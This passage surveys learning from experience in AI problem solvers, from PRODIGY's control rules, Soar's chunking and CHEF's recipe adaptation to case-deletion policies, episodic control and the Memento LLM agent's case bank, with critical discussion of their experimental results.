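*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) attributes PRODIGY's success to nonrecursive explanations. An explanation is recursive if proving a fact requires proving another fact of the same kind. Suppose a robot has to clear the bottom block of a stack. To explain why its first move worked, PRODIGY has to show how the next block up became clear, which depends on the one above that, and so on to the top. The resulting rule describes a stack of one particular height, and its many conditions take a long time to test and seldom all hold. By contrast, a short proof shows that a block can't sit on itself, and the resulting rule applies to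 every block. In Minton's domains, explanations of success tended to be recursive and explanations of failure did not.

Etzioni's theory also predicted that a program might find equally good rules by analysing the definitions of the actions, without solving any training problems. Etzioni wrote such a program, STATIC, and it matched PRODIGY's learned rules in all three of Minton's domains. A later paper, *STATIC*, reports that it acquired its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY and produced up to three times the speed-up. In these domains, experience directed PRODIGY to useful proofs, but a systematic analysis could find such proofs without it.

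However, a rule with a non-recursive explanation can take more time to check than it saves if the problems it covers are rare. Gratch and DeJong built a version of PRODIGY that kept every rule with a non-recursive explanation, and their results cast doubt on this as a test of a rule's value.

Zito-Wolf was not convinced that learning from success is worse in general. The macro-operators of Korf and Iba came from successful sequences of moves and worked well. PRODIGY could learn from a successful choice only if it went on to solve the whole problem, but it had more freedom in choosing which failures to learn from. Minton also didn't report how many rules of each kind PRODIGY had generated before discarding the poor ones, so successes may have produced worse rules or only fewer of them. Zito-Wolf suggested running PRODIGY with one kind of learning at a time to find out.

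Gratch and DeJong came close to such a test when they turned off preference rules in two domains, and PRODIGY planned faster without them. But PRODIGY learns preference rules from both successes and goal conflicts, so this result doesn't separate the effects of the two sources.

### Does every learning system have a utility problem?

In 1990, Lawrence Holder introduced the term "general utility problem" for a learning system's tendency to get worse as it accumulates knowledge of little value. In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry compare it to overfitting, in which a program that classifies examples learns accidental patterns in its training data and makes more mistakes on new cases.

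Chaudhry and Holder tested a simple program that kept every control rule it learned and preferred those that had worked most often. After each training problem, they measured how much matching the program needed to solve a separate set of test problems. In a small language-parsing domain, the amount of matching rose after the first training problem, fell below its starting level, reached its lowest point after the fourth and then rose steadily. In a domain about family relationships, it was lowest after the third. They also built a domain with only one possible rule for each goal. The program had no choice of rules for control rules to guide, so each new control rule only added more matching.

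Holder and Chaudhry concluded that it might be enough to stop learning early, without measuring the utility of each rule. But they could not predict when to stop, so their method still needs a set of test problems to find the lowest point. Their experiments also used very small domains, so the results only weakly support a claim about learning systems in general.

One of PRODIGY's faults does resemble overfitting. Etzioni and Minton found in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* that PRODIGY's rules often retain irrelevant details of the training example. Even the most general rule that one proof can support may be narrower than necessary, because a different proof could have led to a broader one. Unlike an overfitted classifier, which gives wrong answers, an overly specific control rule can be correct and still waste time.

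The quality of PRODIGY's rules depends on its description of the world, because explanation-based learning needs a complete and correct theory of the domain. Zito-Wolf stresses that this kind of learning can only restate what the theory already implies. In Carbonell's mirror example, PRODIGY had to learn by experiment that aluminium prevents polishing, when polishing failed on the coated glass and then succeeded on an uncoated blank. Only then could it prove that polishing had to come before coating. Carbonell described PRODIGY's ability to run such experiments as only partly functional.

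PRODIGY's learned rules reduced the number of unsolved problems across the three domains from 53 to 6 under the 150-second limit. With unlimited time, the rules would not let the planner solve any additional problems.

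## Soar: a new rule from every solved subproblem

PRODIGY used rules of thumb to choose which decisions to learn from, and discarded about four in five of the rules it made. Soar, another problem solver from the 1980s, learns from almost every subproblem it solves and keeps the results. Its designers wanted a single program that could handle puzzles, logic and expert work such as configuring computers, and they hoped one simple learning method would improve its performance on all of these tasks. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) groups this method with Michie's memo functions and the saved plans of STRIPS.

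They called the method chunking, after the psychologists' term for a group of items that a person remembers as a single unit. Newell and Rosenbloom had already used chunks to model how people get faster with practice.

### Decisions and impasses

Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. Its description of the current situation is in a separate working memory. Every decision takes two phases:

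1. All the rules whose conditions hold fire together, and this repeats until no more rules can fire. They add facts to working memory, along with preferences, for example that one move is acceptable or better than another.
2. A fixed procedure compares the preferences and makes a choice, such as which move to try next.

Sometimes the preferences don't settle the choice. Two moves may look equally good, each may count as better than the other, or the rules may have rejected every option or suggested none. In Soar, this is called an impasse. Soar then creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse and works on it with the same two-phase cycle. If it gets stuck again, it creates another subgoal below the first.

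An impasse shows that the rules are incomplete or contradict each other. Chunking takes the missing knowledge that resolves the impasse and saves it as a new rule.

### One move in the Eight Puzzle

Laird and colleagues work through an example from the Eight Puzzle. The top row is 2, 3, 1, the middle row is gap, 8, 4, and the bottom row is 7, 6, 5. Soar's first task is to get the gap into the centre. It can slide tile 8 left, tile 2 down or tile 7 up, and it has no rule for choosing among them.

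1. The three moves tie, so Soar creates a subgoal to compare them and begins with tile 8.
2. No rule can evaluate that move. This is a second impasse, and Soar creates another subgoal, in which it tries the move out in working memory.
3. The gap lands in the centre, so Soar marks the move as successful. The inner subgoal is finished.
4. Soar now prefers this move to the others. The tie is broken, and it slides tile 8 left.

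Soar learns a rule, called a chunk, from each subgoal. The inner subgoal produces a rule that marks a move as successful if it would put the gap where it belongs and every tile is either in place or irrelevant to the current goal. The outer subgoal produces a rule that gives preference to such a move. When a similar position comes up again, these rules fire immediately, and no impasse occurs.

Soar finds a chunk's conditions by working backward from the result. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) gives a schematic example. Facts A to F are in working memory before the subgoal begins. One rule uses A and B to produce G. Two others use C, D, E and F to produce H and I, and a last rule combines H and I into the result, J. Tracing J back leads to C, D, E and F, so the chunk is "if C, D, E and F, then J". A and B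 are left out because they produced only G, which was not used to produce J. The version of Soar that Laird and colleagues tested in 1985 did not trace backward, so a chunk's conditions included every fact already in working memory that was examined during the subgoal, even those examined only while following a dead end.

Soar then replaces the labels of particular objects with variables. The same label always becomes the same variable, and variables that replace different labels must stand for different objects. Fikes and colleagues had rejected a similar replacement for STRIPS because it can make a plan too narrow. Laird and colleagues accepted that risk because if a chunk is too narrow, Soar may just have to learn another one. They reported that the problem had not come up in practice.

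A chunk is general mostly because it leaves out whatever Soar didn't examine while working on the subgoal. In the example, Soar didn't examine the number on the moving tile, so the chunk applies to any tile. This depends on how the programmer describes the puzzle. Korf's program stored a list of positions, with the gap's position first, then tile 1's, then tile 2's and so on. With that description, Soar could not have looked up a position without also naming the tile, and the chunks would have applied only to tiles with particular numbers.

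Soar could also learn Korf's macro-operators without a special mechanism. It stored each sequence of moves as a set of chunks, each of which selected one move when that move was due.

### Chunks that take too long to match

A chunk saves steps but adds matching time, because Soar has to test its conditions against working memory. Tambe and colleagues measured both effects on eight tasks. Chunking cut the number of steps on all of them, by factors of 5 to 14, but on four tasks total matching time stayed about the same or rose. The worst case was the magic square, in which the numbers 1 to 9 must fill a grid so that every line has the same sum. Soar needed 6.6 times fewer steps, but each step took about 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long overall. The cause was a few chunks that were slow to match, as the magic square run had added only five rules.

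Finding a route on a grid shows how this happens. Suppose each point is listed as connected to its four neighbours, and Soar has just found a route of four steps. The resulting chunk applies when four connections lead from the current point to the destination, and it selects the first of them. To test that condition, the matcher follows every connection from the current point, then every connection from each of those points, and so on. That makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches, while the original search needed only four at each step. Soar can use its knowledge to guide an ordinary search but not matching, which always looks for every solution.

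Tambe and colleagues solved this by allowing programmers to give each attribute only one value when they describe a task. "Connected" had four values for every point, so programmers have to replace it with "up", "down", "left" and "right". The matcher then never has to branch, and the work of matching a chunk grows only in proportion to its number of conditions.

The restriction makes chunks less general. One learned from the route up, right, up, right needs four partial matches, but it works only for destinations in that direction. Covering all 25 points that a four-step route can reach takes 25 chunks and 100 partial matches, which is still fewer than the general chunk's 340. The gap widens quickly with distance. For ten-step routes, the formulas give about 1.4 million partial matches for the general chunk and 1,210 for the 121 specific ones.

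The table gives total running times, to the nearest tenth of a second, for the four tasks with expensive chunks.

| Task | Unrestricted, before learning | After | Chunks | Restricted, before learning | After | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 28.7 | 34.6 | 11 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 86 |
| Two queens | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Grid | 23.4 | 12.7 | 17 | 19.8 | 3.1 | 142 |
| Magic square | 13.9 | 18.7 | 5 | 12.6 | 2.7 | 5 |

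The researchers picked extra training problems by hand until the restricted chunks covered as much as the general ones, and the table leaves out the time this took. A fairer test used 20 random Eight Puzzles, with Soar learning throughout. The restricted version needed more decisions but was faster on every puzzle.

The restriction helps less in some tasks, such as reaching any leaf of a branching tree. The restricted system needs a separate chunk for every leaf, and matching them all takes as much work as matching the one general chunk. Even then, the matching work builds up gradually, whereas a single slow-to-match chunk can add all of it at once. Programmers also have to replace unordered sets with lists or other structures, which are less convenient. Tambe and colleagues converted a Soar system of about 450 rules in two days, though they expected other conversions to be harder.

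PRODIGY dealt with the same problem by measuring each rule and deleting the bad ones. Tambe and colleagues ruled this out because Soar's design doesn't allow the program to examine its own rules, and they didn't want a fixed mechanism making such decisions without enough knowledge. That principle is demanding given how rare the problem was, since only these four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history had produced chunks that were slow to match. But Soar was supposed to run without supervision, and one new rule could bring it to a halt even if learning made it faster on average.

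### Ten thousand chunks in Dispatcher-Soar

The restriction leaves a second problem, which Tambe and colleagues called the average growth effect: many chunks that are each quick to match can together slow a system down as much as one chunk that is slow to match. In their grid task, the time per step roughly doubled after the system learned 142 of these quick chunks. At that rate, a system with thousands of chunks would be unusable.

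In 1992, Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell tested this with Dispatcher-Soar, a program that sends messages to the right people in an organization. A typical request is to reach everyone involved in marketing for a certain project. Details of the organization's 61 people are in an external database, so the program has to write queries and interpret the answers. It started with 1,819 rules and solved 200 randomly generated problems, keeping every chunk for the problems that followed.

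By the end it had learned 10,112 chunks, for a total of 11,931 rules. About 30% of the chunks helped it choose between methods, 32% carried out parts of the task and 38% stored answers from the database. It solved 42 of the problems without consulting the database. Overall, it learned at a steady rate of one chunk every 6.3 decision cycles, although some parts of the program had almost stopped learning while others were speeding up.

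The matching work per decision cycle did not increase, and if anything fell slightly, even though the matcher's network of tests had grown eightfold. Doorenbos and colleagues rejected several explanations, including that the chunks shared most of their tests or hardly ever matched. The total time per cycle did rise, starting at 1.28 seconds and increasing by 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks. That time includes everything Soar does in a cycle, such as building chunks and recording its own activity, and the researchers could not say which part caused the increase.

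To measure the benefit, they set aside ten other problems and tried them at intervals, each time with only the chunks from the main series. The average number of decision cycles per problem fell to about a seventh. The decline followed a power law, in which each doubling of experience reduces the work by the same proportion. A sevenfold reduction over 200 problems works out at a little over a fifth per doubling. Psychologists find the same pattern when people practise a skill. Because the cycles became slower, the gain in time was only roughly fivefold.

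Only 10.3% of the chunks ever fired on a later problem in the series. Doorenbos and colleagues thought this was reasonable, since chunks from the last few problems had little chance to be useful. Other chunks, including 55 built by one part of the program, never fired because a higher-level chunk always resolved the situation first. Both explanations are plausible, but more experience won't make the second group of chunks useful.

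### From ten thousand rules to a million

Other systems did not behave like Dispatcher-Soar. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) examined several larger ones, including one that had learned 113,938 rules, and found that the standard matching methods did not scale well. In these systems, the number of rules affected by each change in working memory grew with the total number of rules. *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) tested a varied set of Soar programs that each learned at least 100,000 rules. In every one, matching with the best existing methods slowed in proportion to the number of rules.

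Much of this work was avoidable. Soar's matcher, Rete, is a network that stores partial matches and extends them one condition at a time. Suppose a rule needs a red block that stands on a table. If there are no red blocks, a new fact about tables can't complete the rule, but Rete still passes that fact to the part of the network that combines the two conditions. With 100,000 rules, these useless checks take up most of the matching time.

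Doorenbos disconnected a meeting point from one of its two inputs whenever the other was empty, and reconnected it when something arrived at the empty input. The 1993 paper did this for one side, and *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* added the other. Disconnecting both sides at once would make the network miss real matches, so the two changes can interfere with each other. The later paper includes a method that provably minimizes this interference.

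With 100,000 rules, the improved matcher was about 100 times faster than the standard one. It eliminated the slowdown in all but one of the test systems and greatly reduced it in the remaining one. In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom credit this line of work with showing that a system can learn over a million rules while the computation needed to match them grows more slowly than their number.

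Doorenbos saw faster matching as a complement to PRODIGY's policy of deleting rules that take more time to match than they save, which was not enough by itself. If matching slows with every rule, a system that deletes such rules will never acquire more than a moderate number, and Doorenbos thought AI would eventually need vast amounts of knowledge. With a faster matcher, a rule that once took too long to match may be worth keeping. But a faster matcher can't help with a single rule that is slow to match by itself, and matching one unrestricted rule can still take exponential time.

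### A limit on the cost of each rule

Kim and Rosenbloom took up that remaining problem without restricting how programmers describe tasks. They called a rule expensive if using it takes more work than the problem solving it came from, and asked how a summary could ever cost more than the original. Their answer was that learning throws away too much information. They studied a version of Soar that used standard explanation-based learning in place of chunking, and found three kinds of loss:

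- The learned rule leaves out the control rules that guided the original search, so the matcher explores every path instead of the one that Soar followed.
- During problem solving, Soar merges results that are the same and processes them once. The learned rule handles each of them separately.
- The original reasoning had separate branches, but the learned rule strings all their conditions together in one list, so the matcher combines facts that have nothing to do with each other.

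Their modified method keeps this information in the rule. They proved that, in the same situation, matching such a rule never generates more partial matches than the original problem solving did. On a grid problem, an ordinary learned rule produced as many as 3,989 partial matches at a single condition, while the corresponding new rule never produced more than four.

Running times differed just as much. On six-step grid routes, ordinary learned rules made the program eight times slower than no learning, and on seven-step routes about eighty times slower. The new rules cut the time to less than half that without learning. On the task of placing four queens on a small board so that none attacks another, the ordinary method ran out of memory after more than eight million partial matches, while the new rules made the program three to four times faster. An earlier experiment by Kim and Rosenbloom,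 published in 1996, shows that the third kind of loss slows the program even without the first. With the control rules kept but the conditions in a single list, learning still tripled the average time on grid problems, from 0.46 to 1.42 seconds. Keeping the branches reduced it to 0.34 seconds.

The new rules are somewhat more specific than ordinary ones, but less specific than those learned under Tambe and colleagues' restriction. The proof covers only the situation in which Soar learned the rule. The same rule could take longer to match in a different situation, although Kim and Rosenbloom had not seen this happen. They expected their method to work with Doorenbos's matcher but had not yet analysed the combination.

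### Fast rules and correct rules

This research largely settled the question of speed. Programmers can limit how long a single rule takes to match by restricting its conditions or preserving the structure of the original reasoning, and a better matcher can handle very many rules. None of this research measured whether the rules were correct. A chunk repeats the subgoal's conclusion, so if the reasoning was wrong, Soar will reach the same wrong answer faster next time.

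A chunk can also become wrong after Soar has learned it. Dispatcher-Soar's stored database answers are the clearest example, because they are meant to replace further queries. Doorenbos and colleagues ran all 200 problems on the same organization. If someone had moved to another department halfway through, an old chunk could have kept supplying the previous answer, and the program would not have sent the query that would have corrected it. The outdated chunk would have stayed in memory, because chunking only adds rules and Soar can't inspect the ones it has.

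## CHEF and Memento: adapting the solution to a similar past problem

STRIPS, PRODIGY and Soar generalise an experience before they store it. A case-based reasoning program instead stores a case, which is a particular problem with its solution and outcome, and works out what carries over only when a new problem arrives. This avoids having to guess in advance which details will matter, but the program must then find the right case and adapt it.

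### Schank's dynamic memory and CYRUS

The approach grew out of research at Yale University on how people understand stories. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, proposed that people use structures called memory organization packets, or MOPs, to interpret new experiences and organise memories of old ones. Schank (2009), in *Memory Organization Packets*, defines a MOP as a set of scenes directed toward a goal. Visits to a doctor and to a dentist can share a waiting-room scene, so what a person learns in one waiting room is available in the other. Schank's 1982 book *Dynamic Memory* developed this into a theory in which each new experience can change the structures used to interpret it.

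Much of the evidence came from remindings. In one of Schank's examples, a man complains that his wife won't cook his steak as rare as he likes it, and a friend remembers a barber who wouldn't cut his hair as short as he wanted. In both cases someone asked for a service and got a milder version of it, a connection that a search for similar words would miss.

Failed expectations were an important source of remindings in this theory. Riesbeck's *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning* describes ALFRED, a preliminary program about political economics. When one of ALFRED's rules failed, the program attached the failure and its correction to the rule, and retrieved them the next time the same rule failed. It changed the rule itself only when it could sort the exceptions into classes.

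Aamodt and Plaza's survey *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994) identifies Janet Kolodner's CYRUS (1983) as the first system that might be called a case-based reasoner. CYRUS answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. Suppose it has stored a meeting in Moscow about arms control and receives a report of another in Jerusalem about a peace treaty. It creates a general entry for diplomatic meetings and records there what the two have in common, such as the presence of a foreign minister. It then files each meeting under the features that distinguish it, so "place: Moscow" and "topic: arms control" both lead to the first meeting.

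Since every difference adds another path, the number of paths can grow very quickly as cases accumulate. CYRUS limited the growth by using only a small vocabulary of features. Kolodner also started a second database for Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie. It began with the same structure but developed somewhat different categories, because the two men had done different things.

### Beef and broccoli in CHEF

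Kristian Hammond's CHEF, published in 1986, used recalled events to make plans, which CYRUS did not do. It invented Szechwan recipes by changing old ones. One of Hammond's examples is a request for a stir-fried dish of beef and broccoli.

1. CHEF looks for a recipe that meets as many of the goals as possible. It finds beef with green beans, which matches on the beef and the stir-frying and also contains a crisp vegetable.
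2. It replaces the beans with broccoli and adds a step to chop the broccoli.
3. It runs the new recipe in a simulator, a set of rules about what each cooking step does to the ingredients. The broccoli comes out soggy.
4. It traces the result back through those rules. Frying beef releases liquid, the broccoli is in the same pan, and broccoli that cooks in liquid goes soggy.
5. This explanation fits a general type of failure, in which a side effect of one step spoils a condition that a simultaneous step needs. CHEF has repair strategies for each type. Here it splits the step, so that the cook fries the broccoli alone, takes it out, fries the beef and then puts the broccoli back.
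6. It stores the repaired recipe under the goals it meets and the problem it avoids. It also records which features of the request predict that problem.

When someone later asks for chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicts that the vegetable will go soggy, so it looks for a recipe that avoids this and uses the one for beef and broccoli as its starting point. The earlier failure changed which case CHEF retrieves, so it gets the new dish right without repeating the mistake.

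CHEF generalises its failures by explanation-based learning, as PRODIGY did, but keeps its recipes as particular cases. It can explain a soggy vegetable only if its rules cover the liquid that meat releases. Schank and Leake's (1989) program SWALE instead produces explanations by adapting old ones to new situations.

Hammond's evidence was mostly worked examples like this one, evaluated in the simulator. They show clearly how a stored failure can help, but not how often it would help a real cook.

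### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Aamodt and Plaza reduced systems of this kind to a cycle of four steps, which most later work has adopted:

- **Retrieve** the most similar case or cases.
- **Reuse** their information to propose a solution.
- **Revise** the solution after testing it.
- **Retain** whatever is likely to be useful later.

In CHEF, these steps are finding the green-bean recipe, swapping the vegetable, repairing the recipe after the simulation and storing the new dish. Most programs have no simulator, so the test takes place outside the program and can be slow. In medicine, it may take months to find out whether a treatment worked. Aamodt and Plaza advise storing the case in the meantime, marked as not yet evaluated.

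Programs also differ in how they judge similarity. CYRUS compared mostly surface features. CASEY, which diagnosed heart failure, stored the causal explanation of each diagnosis and searched first by the heart states in that explanation, then by the observed symptoms. Two patients with different symptoms could therefore match if the same thing was wrong with them. This kind of search needs a causal model, which many fields lack.

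Companies were already using case-based systems by 1990. General Dynamics used one to choose and fit valves in ships' pipelines, after a rule-based version begun in 1986 had proved brittle and hard to maintain. From December 1990 to September 1991, engineers used the case-based system on 20,000 non-standard problems. Costs were about 10% lower than with the earlier manual procedure, which saved $240,000. The system had cost about $750,000 to develop. These figures don't show how it would have compared with a well-maintained rule-based system.

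### Storing the reasoning behind a solution

In the 1980s, Jaime Carbonell distinguished two ways to reuse a past solution. A program can transform the old solution into a new one, as CHEF does when it swaps ingredients in a recipe. But a recipe doesn't record why its steps are in a particular order. The other method is to store the decisions that produced the solution and the reasons for them, then go through those decisions again. Carbonell called this derivational analogy, and Manuela Veloso built it into PRODIGY in a system called Analogy/Prodigy.

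According to Aamodt and Plaza, a case of this second kind contains the subgoals the planner considered, the alternatives it generated, the reasons for its choices and the paths that failed. Given a new problem, the planner replays the old decisions, trying the successful choices first and avoiding the failed ones. If the old plan fails, the planner goes back to ordinary planning.

In PRODIGY's telescope mirror example, a stored solution would be "polish, then coat", while a stored derivation would also record that the blank needed polishing because it was rough, and that coating it first led to a dead end. If the next blank is already polished, the replay can skip polishing because the reason for it is gone. A program with only the two-step solution would need a separate rule for when polishing is unnecessary.

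This approach requires a larger case and a planner that can record its reasons in a form it can check later. Transforming a finished solution requires no such planner, but it takes a lot of knowledge about which changes are safe in the domain.

### Which cases to forget

PRODIGY could delete control rules and still solve the same problems, only more slowly. If a system has a case library but no planner, deleting the only case that can solve a certain kind of problem removes its ability to solve that kind of problem.

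In 1995, Barry Smyth and Mark Keane proposed a deletion policy that takes this into account. It relies on two sets. The coverage of a case is the set of problems that the program can solve by adapting it. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it. A case is safe to delete if some other case covers every problem it covers, including its own.

A library might hold three recipes: beef and broccoli, chicken with snow peas, and strawberry soufflé. The program can adapt the beef recipe to make the chicken dish or pork with asparagus, but it can adapt the chicken recipe only to make the pork dish. It can't make the soufflé by adapting either of the other recipes.

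| Case | Problems it can solve | Cases that can solve its own problem | Safe to delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef and broccoli | Beef, chicken and pork dishes | Itself only | No |
| Chicken with snow peas | Chicken and pork dishes | Itself, beef and broccoli | Yes |
| Strawberry soufflé | Soufflé | Itself only | No |

A rule based on use, like the one in Samuel's checkers program, would delete the soufflé if nobody had ordered it for a while and keep the popular chicken dish. Smyth and Keane's policy would delete the chicken dish first and keep the soufflé. It also has to treat some cases as a group, because if two cases can each solve the other's problem, the program can delete either one but not both. When space is so short that the program must lose some ability, it deletes the irreplaceable cases last.

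Nobody can list every problem a program will meet, so Smyth and Keane used the problems already in the library as a sample of them. Their policy also assumes that the stored solutions are right, so it protects a wrong case with no neighbours in the library because that case looks irreplaceable.

### Episodic control

Similarity alone doesn't say how well an old action worked out. In *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), Charles Blundell and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the outcome part of the lookup, for an agent that plays video games. For every situation s and action a, the agent stores the highest return R, meaning the total of later rewards, that it has ever obtained after taking a in s:

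Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), R)

In a new situation, the agent averages the stored values for each action from the most similar past situations. If the best returns from three such situations are 100, 80 and 60 for firing and 120, 30 and 30 for moving left, the averages are 80 and 60, so it fires. A single good result can change its play at once, whereas a neural network usually needs many small updates. The agent learned faster than leading neural-network methods on several Atari games, though it didn't always finish with a better score. Storing only the best return also makes the agent overrate actions when results depend partly on luck, because one lucky return stays in the table however often the same action fails afterwards.

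*Neural Episodic Control*, a 2017 follow-up, used a weighted average in which closer situations count more. Language agents can use the same calculation, with the "action" being the choice of which case to read before starting the task.

### Memento's case bank

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep research agent built on this idea. The agent answers hard questions by searching the web, reading files and running code, sometimes over dozens of steps. It uses two language models without changing their weights. GPT-4.1, the planner, divides the question into subtasks, and o3 or o4-mini carries them out with the tools.

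Each case has the form (s, a, r), where s is the task, a is the plan and r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent adds a case when it finishes a task and keeps only the final step of the trajectory to save space. It also stores failures in the case bank, so the planner can see what to avoid. This is mostly Carbonell's first kind of reuse. The planner gets old plans and their results, and the language model adapts the plans, which CHEF did with rules.

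Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour with one formula:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

The sum runs over all cases c in the case bank M, where μ is the probability of selecting a case and p is the probability that the language model then produces plan a. Since the language model is fixed, the agent can improve only by enlarging the case bank or improving μ.

The simple version of Memento selects cases by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The other version trains a selector, a small neural network with two layers, to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s after reading case c. After each result, training reduces this loss:

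L = −r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

Suppose the selector gives a case a value of 0.8. If the agent succeeds, the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If it fails, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, and training lowers the estimate much more than a success would have raised it. The selector can therefore learn to skip a case that resembles the task but tends to lead to failed plans.

In the underlying theory, the agent selects cases at random, with better ones more likely:

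μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, c′)/α)

The sum again runs over the whole case bank, and α sets how random the choice is. With three cases valued at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the agent would choose the best one about 79% of the time with α at 0.2, but only 44% of the time with α at 1. The working system drops the randomness and takes the highest-valued cases. Zhou and colleagues also worked out a version based on episodic control, in which a case's value for a new task is a weighted average of its values on similar past tasks. They didn't need it because Memento chooses cases for a whole plan and gets a single result, which makes the small network straightforward to train.

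This version trains the selector but not the LLM, so the paper's subtitle, "Fine-tuning LLM Agents without Fine-tuning LLMs", is accurate. Part of what the agent has learned is in the selector's weights, where nobody can read it or correct it entry by entry. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) used Memento as a comparison method on mathematics problems and chose the similarity version to avoid adding a trainable module.

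PATDEX, a German system for diagnosing technical faults, learned from outcomes before Memento did. It kept a table of weights for how relevant each feature was to each diagnosis and adjusted them after successes and failures. It learned which features should count in a match, whereas Memento's selector scores a task and a case together.

The loss formula has one case and one result, but the planner usually reads several cases at once. If it reads four and succeeds, the result doesn't show which of them helped, or whether the planner would have succeeded without any of them.

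### Memento with and without cases

Memento's best-known result is 87.88% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need several steps and tools. This was the highest score among the systems compared in June 2025. A question counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and the agent filled its case bank over three passes through the same questions. With a single attempt, the same pair of models scored 70.91%. On the separate test questions, Memento scored 79.40% using the cases from validation. Zhou and colleagues don't report a GAIA score without the case bank, so it's hard to tell from these results how much the cases contributed.

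Memento does report a no-memory baseline on three other benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level academic questions, SimpleQA has short factual ones, and DeepResearcher combines seven sets of questions for web research. F1 measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer's. For the match score, a language model judges whether the two answers agree in meaning.

| Benchmark | F1 without cases | F1 with cases | Match without cases | Match with cases |
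|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.2 | 26.7 | 17.4 | 24.4 |
| SimpleQA | 81.0 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| DeepResearcher | 59.9 | 66.6 | 72.2 | 80.4 |

The cases raised scores on all three by 4 to 8 points. Adding the planner to a model that already had the tools raised F1 more than the cases did, by 11 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 29 on DeepResearcher.

Zhou and colleagues also compare Memento with DeepResearcher's own agent, which learned by changing its weights and reached an F1 of 51.8. This isn't a fair comparison of memory and training, because Memento used much stronger models than the trained agent's 7-billion-parameter one and already scored 59.9 without any cases.

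A further experiment on DeepResearcher ran for five rounds, with the case bank growing along the way. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Version of Memento | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.65 | 84.47 |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 84.85 |
| Cases chosen by the trained selector | 80.46 | 85.44 |

Zhou and colleagues present the rising scores as evidence that memory lets an agent keep learning. But the version without cases also rose by almost 6 points, and they don't explain why. The full system's lead shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, and the trained selector finished only 0.6 points ahead of plain similarity. On the same benchmark, the benefit was thus 8 points in one experiment and about 1 in another. The tables have no margins of error, and given what Ye and colleagues found about noise in such tests, a difference of half a point may be due to chance.

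The most convincing result comes from new kinds of question, where the agent could not have looked up its own earlier attempt at the same question. Memento collected cases on four of the seven DeepResearcher sets and then answered questions from the other three, reading the four most relevant cases each time. Accuracy improved by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

Memento needed only a few cases at a time. On DeepResearcher, its match score rose from 72.2 with no cases to 77.9 with one and 78.5 with four, then slipped to 78.1 with 32. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small, well-chosen memory works best, and they criticise other systems for adding cases until the burden of searching outweighs the benefit. Memento has no rule for deleting cases either, so its case bank only grows. With about 3,000 questions, the bank never became large enough to test whether this causes the same problem.

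### Similar cases with opposite answers

Choosing cases by similarity assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. *Online Boundary-Aware Memory for Case-Based Reasoning Agents* (Dong and Shang, 2026), a study from Amazon, examines what happens when they don't. In one example, a 63-year-old man has shortness of breath, a productive cough and a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Without boundary-aware memory, the agent diagnoses a flare-up of COPD. But the man also has cystic fibrosis, and the correct diagnosis is bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways. Most of his profile fits both diagnoses, so a search can return old cases of each without identifying the detail that distinguishes them.

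Dong and Shang add a second kind of entry to the memory for this purpose. A boundary entry describes what the similar cases share, the possible outcomes, and the feature that distinguishes those outcomes. In this example, the entry records that cystic fibrosis points to bronchiectasis, while smoking together with flare-ups points to COPD.

The system looks for such boundaries by checking whether the retrieved cases agree. It normally retrieves five and calculates the share of pairs with the same outcome. If three patients had COPD and two had bronchiectasis, four of the ten pairs agree, or 40%. That is below the threshold of 50%, so a language model compares the new case with the most similar one that had a different outcome and writes a boundary entry, which later cases refine. If the retrieved cases mostly agree and the new case fits them, the system stores it only 30% of the time because,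 according to research on case deletion, such cases are largely redundant.

Dong and Shang tested this on four tasks in which the agent learned the correct answer after each case. The table gives percentage accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4 as the fixed model.

| Task | No memory | Similar past cases | With boundary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right legal holding | 78.8 | 80.7 | 82.5 |
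| Diagnosis, 49 possible conditions | 75.3 | 86.2 | 91.9 |
| Detecting phishing emails | 80.5 | 89.4 | 92.6 |
| Detecting fake reviews | 59.3 | 65.0 | 66.3 |

Plain retrieval of similar cases still beat having no memory on every task, even though conflicting cases limit it. Boundary entries helped most in diagnosis, where many conditions share symptoms. In five runs on the legal and diagnosis tasks, the two methods' ranges of results didn't overlap. Storing every redundant case made the results slightly worse.

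This comparison did not include Memento. Its trained selector could in principle learn to favour the bronchiectasis cases for a patient with cystic fibrosis, because it learns from results as well as from similarity. It would first need enough failures to learn from, and an embedding that a single phrase in a long patient history can noticeably change.

The boundary method can also discard useful cases. If the neighbours agree and the new case contradicts them, the system discards it as noise, even though it could be the first patient with an unusual condition. Smyth and Keane's policy would keep such a case as irreplaceable.

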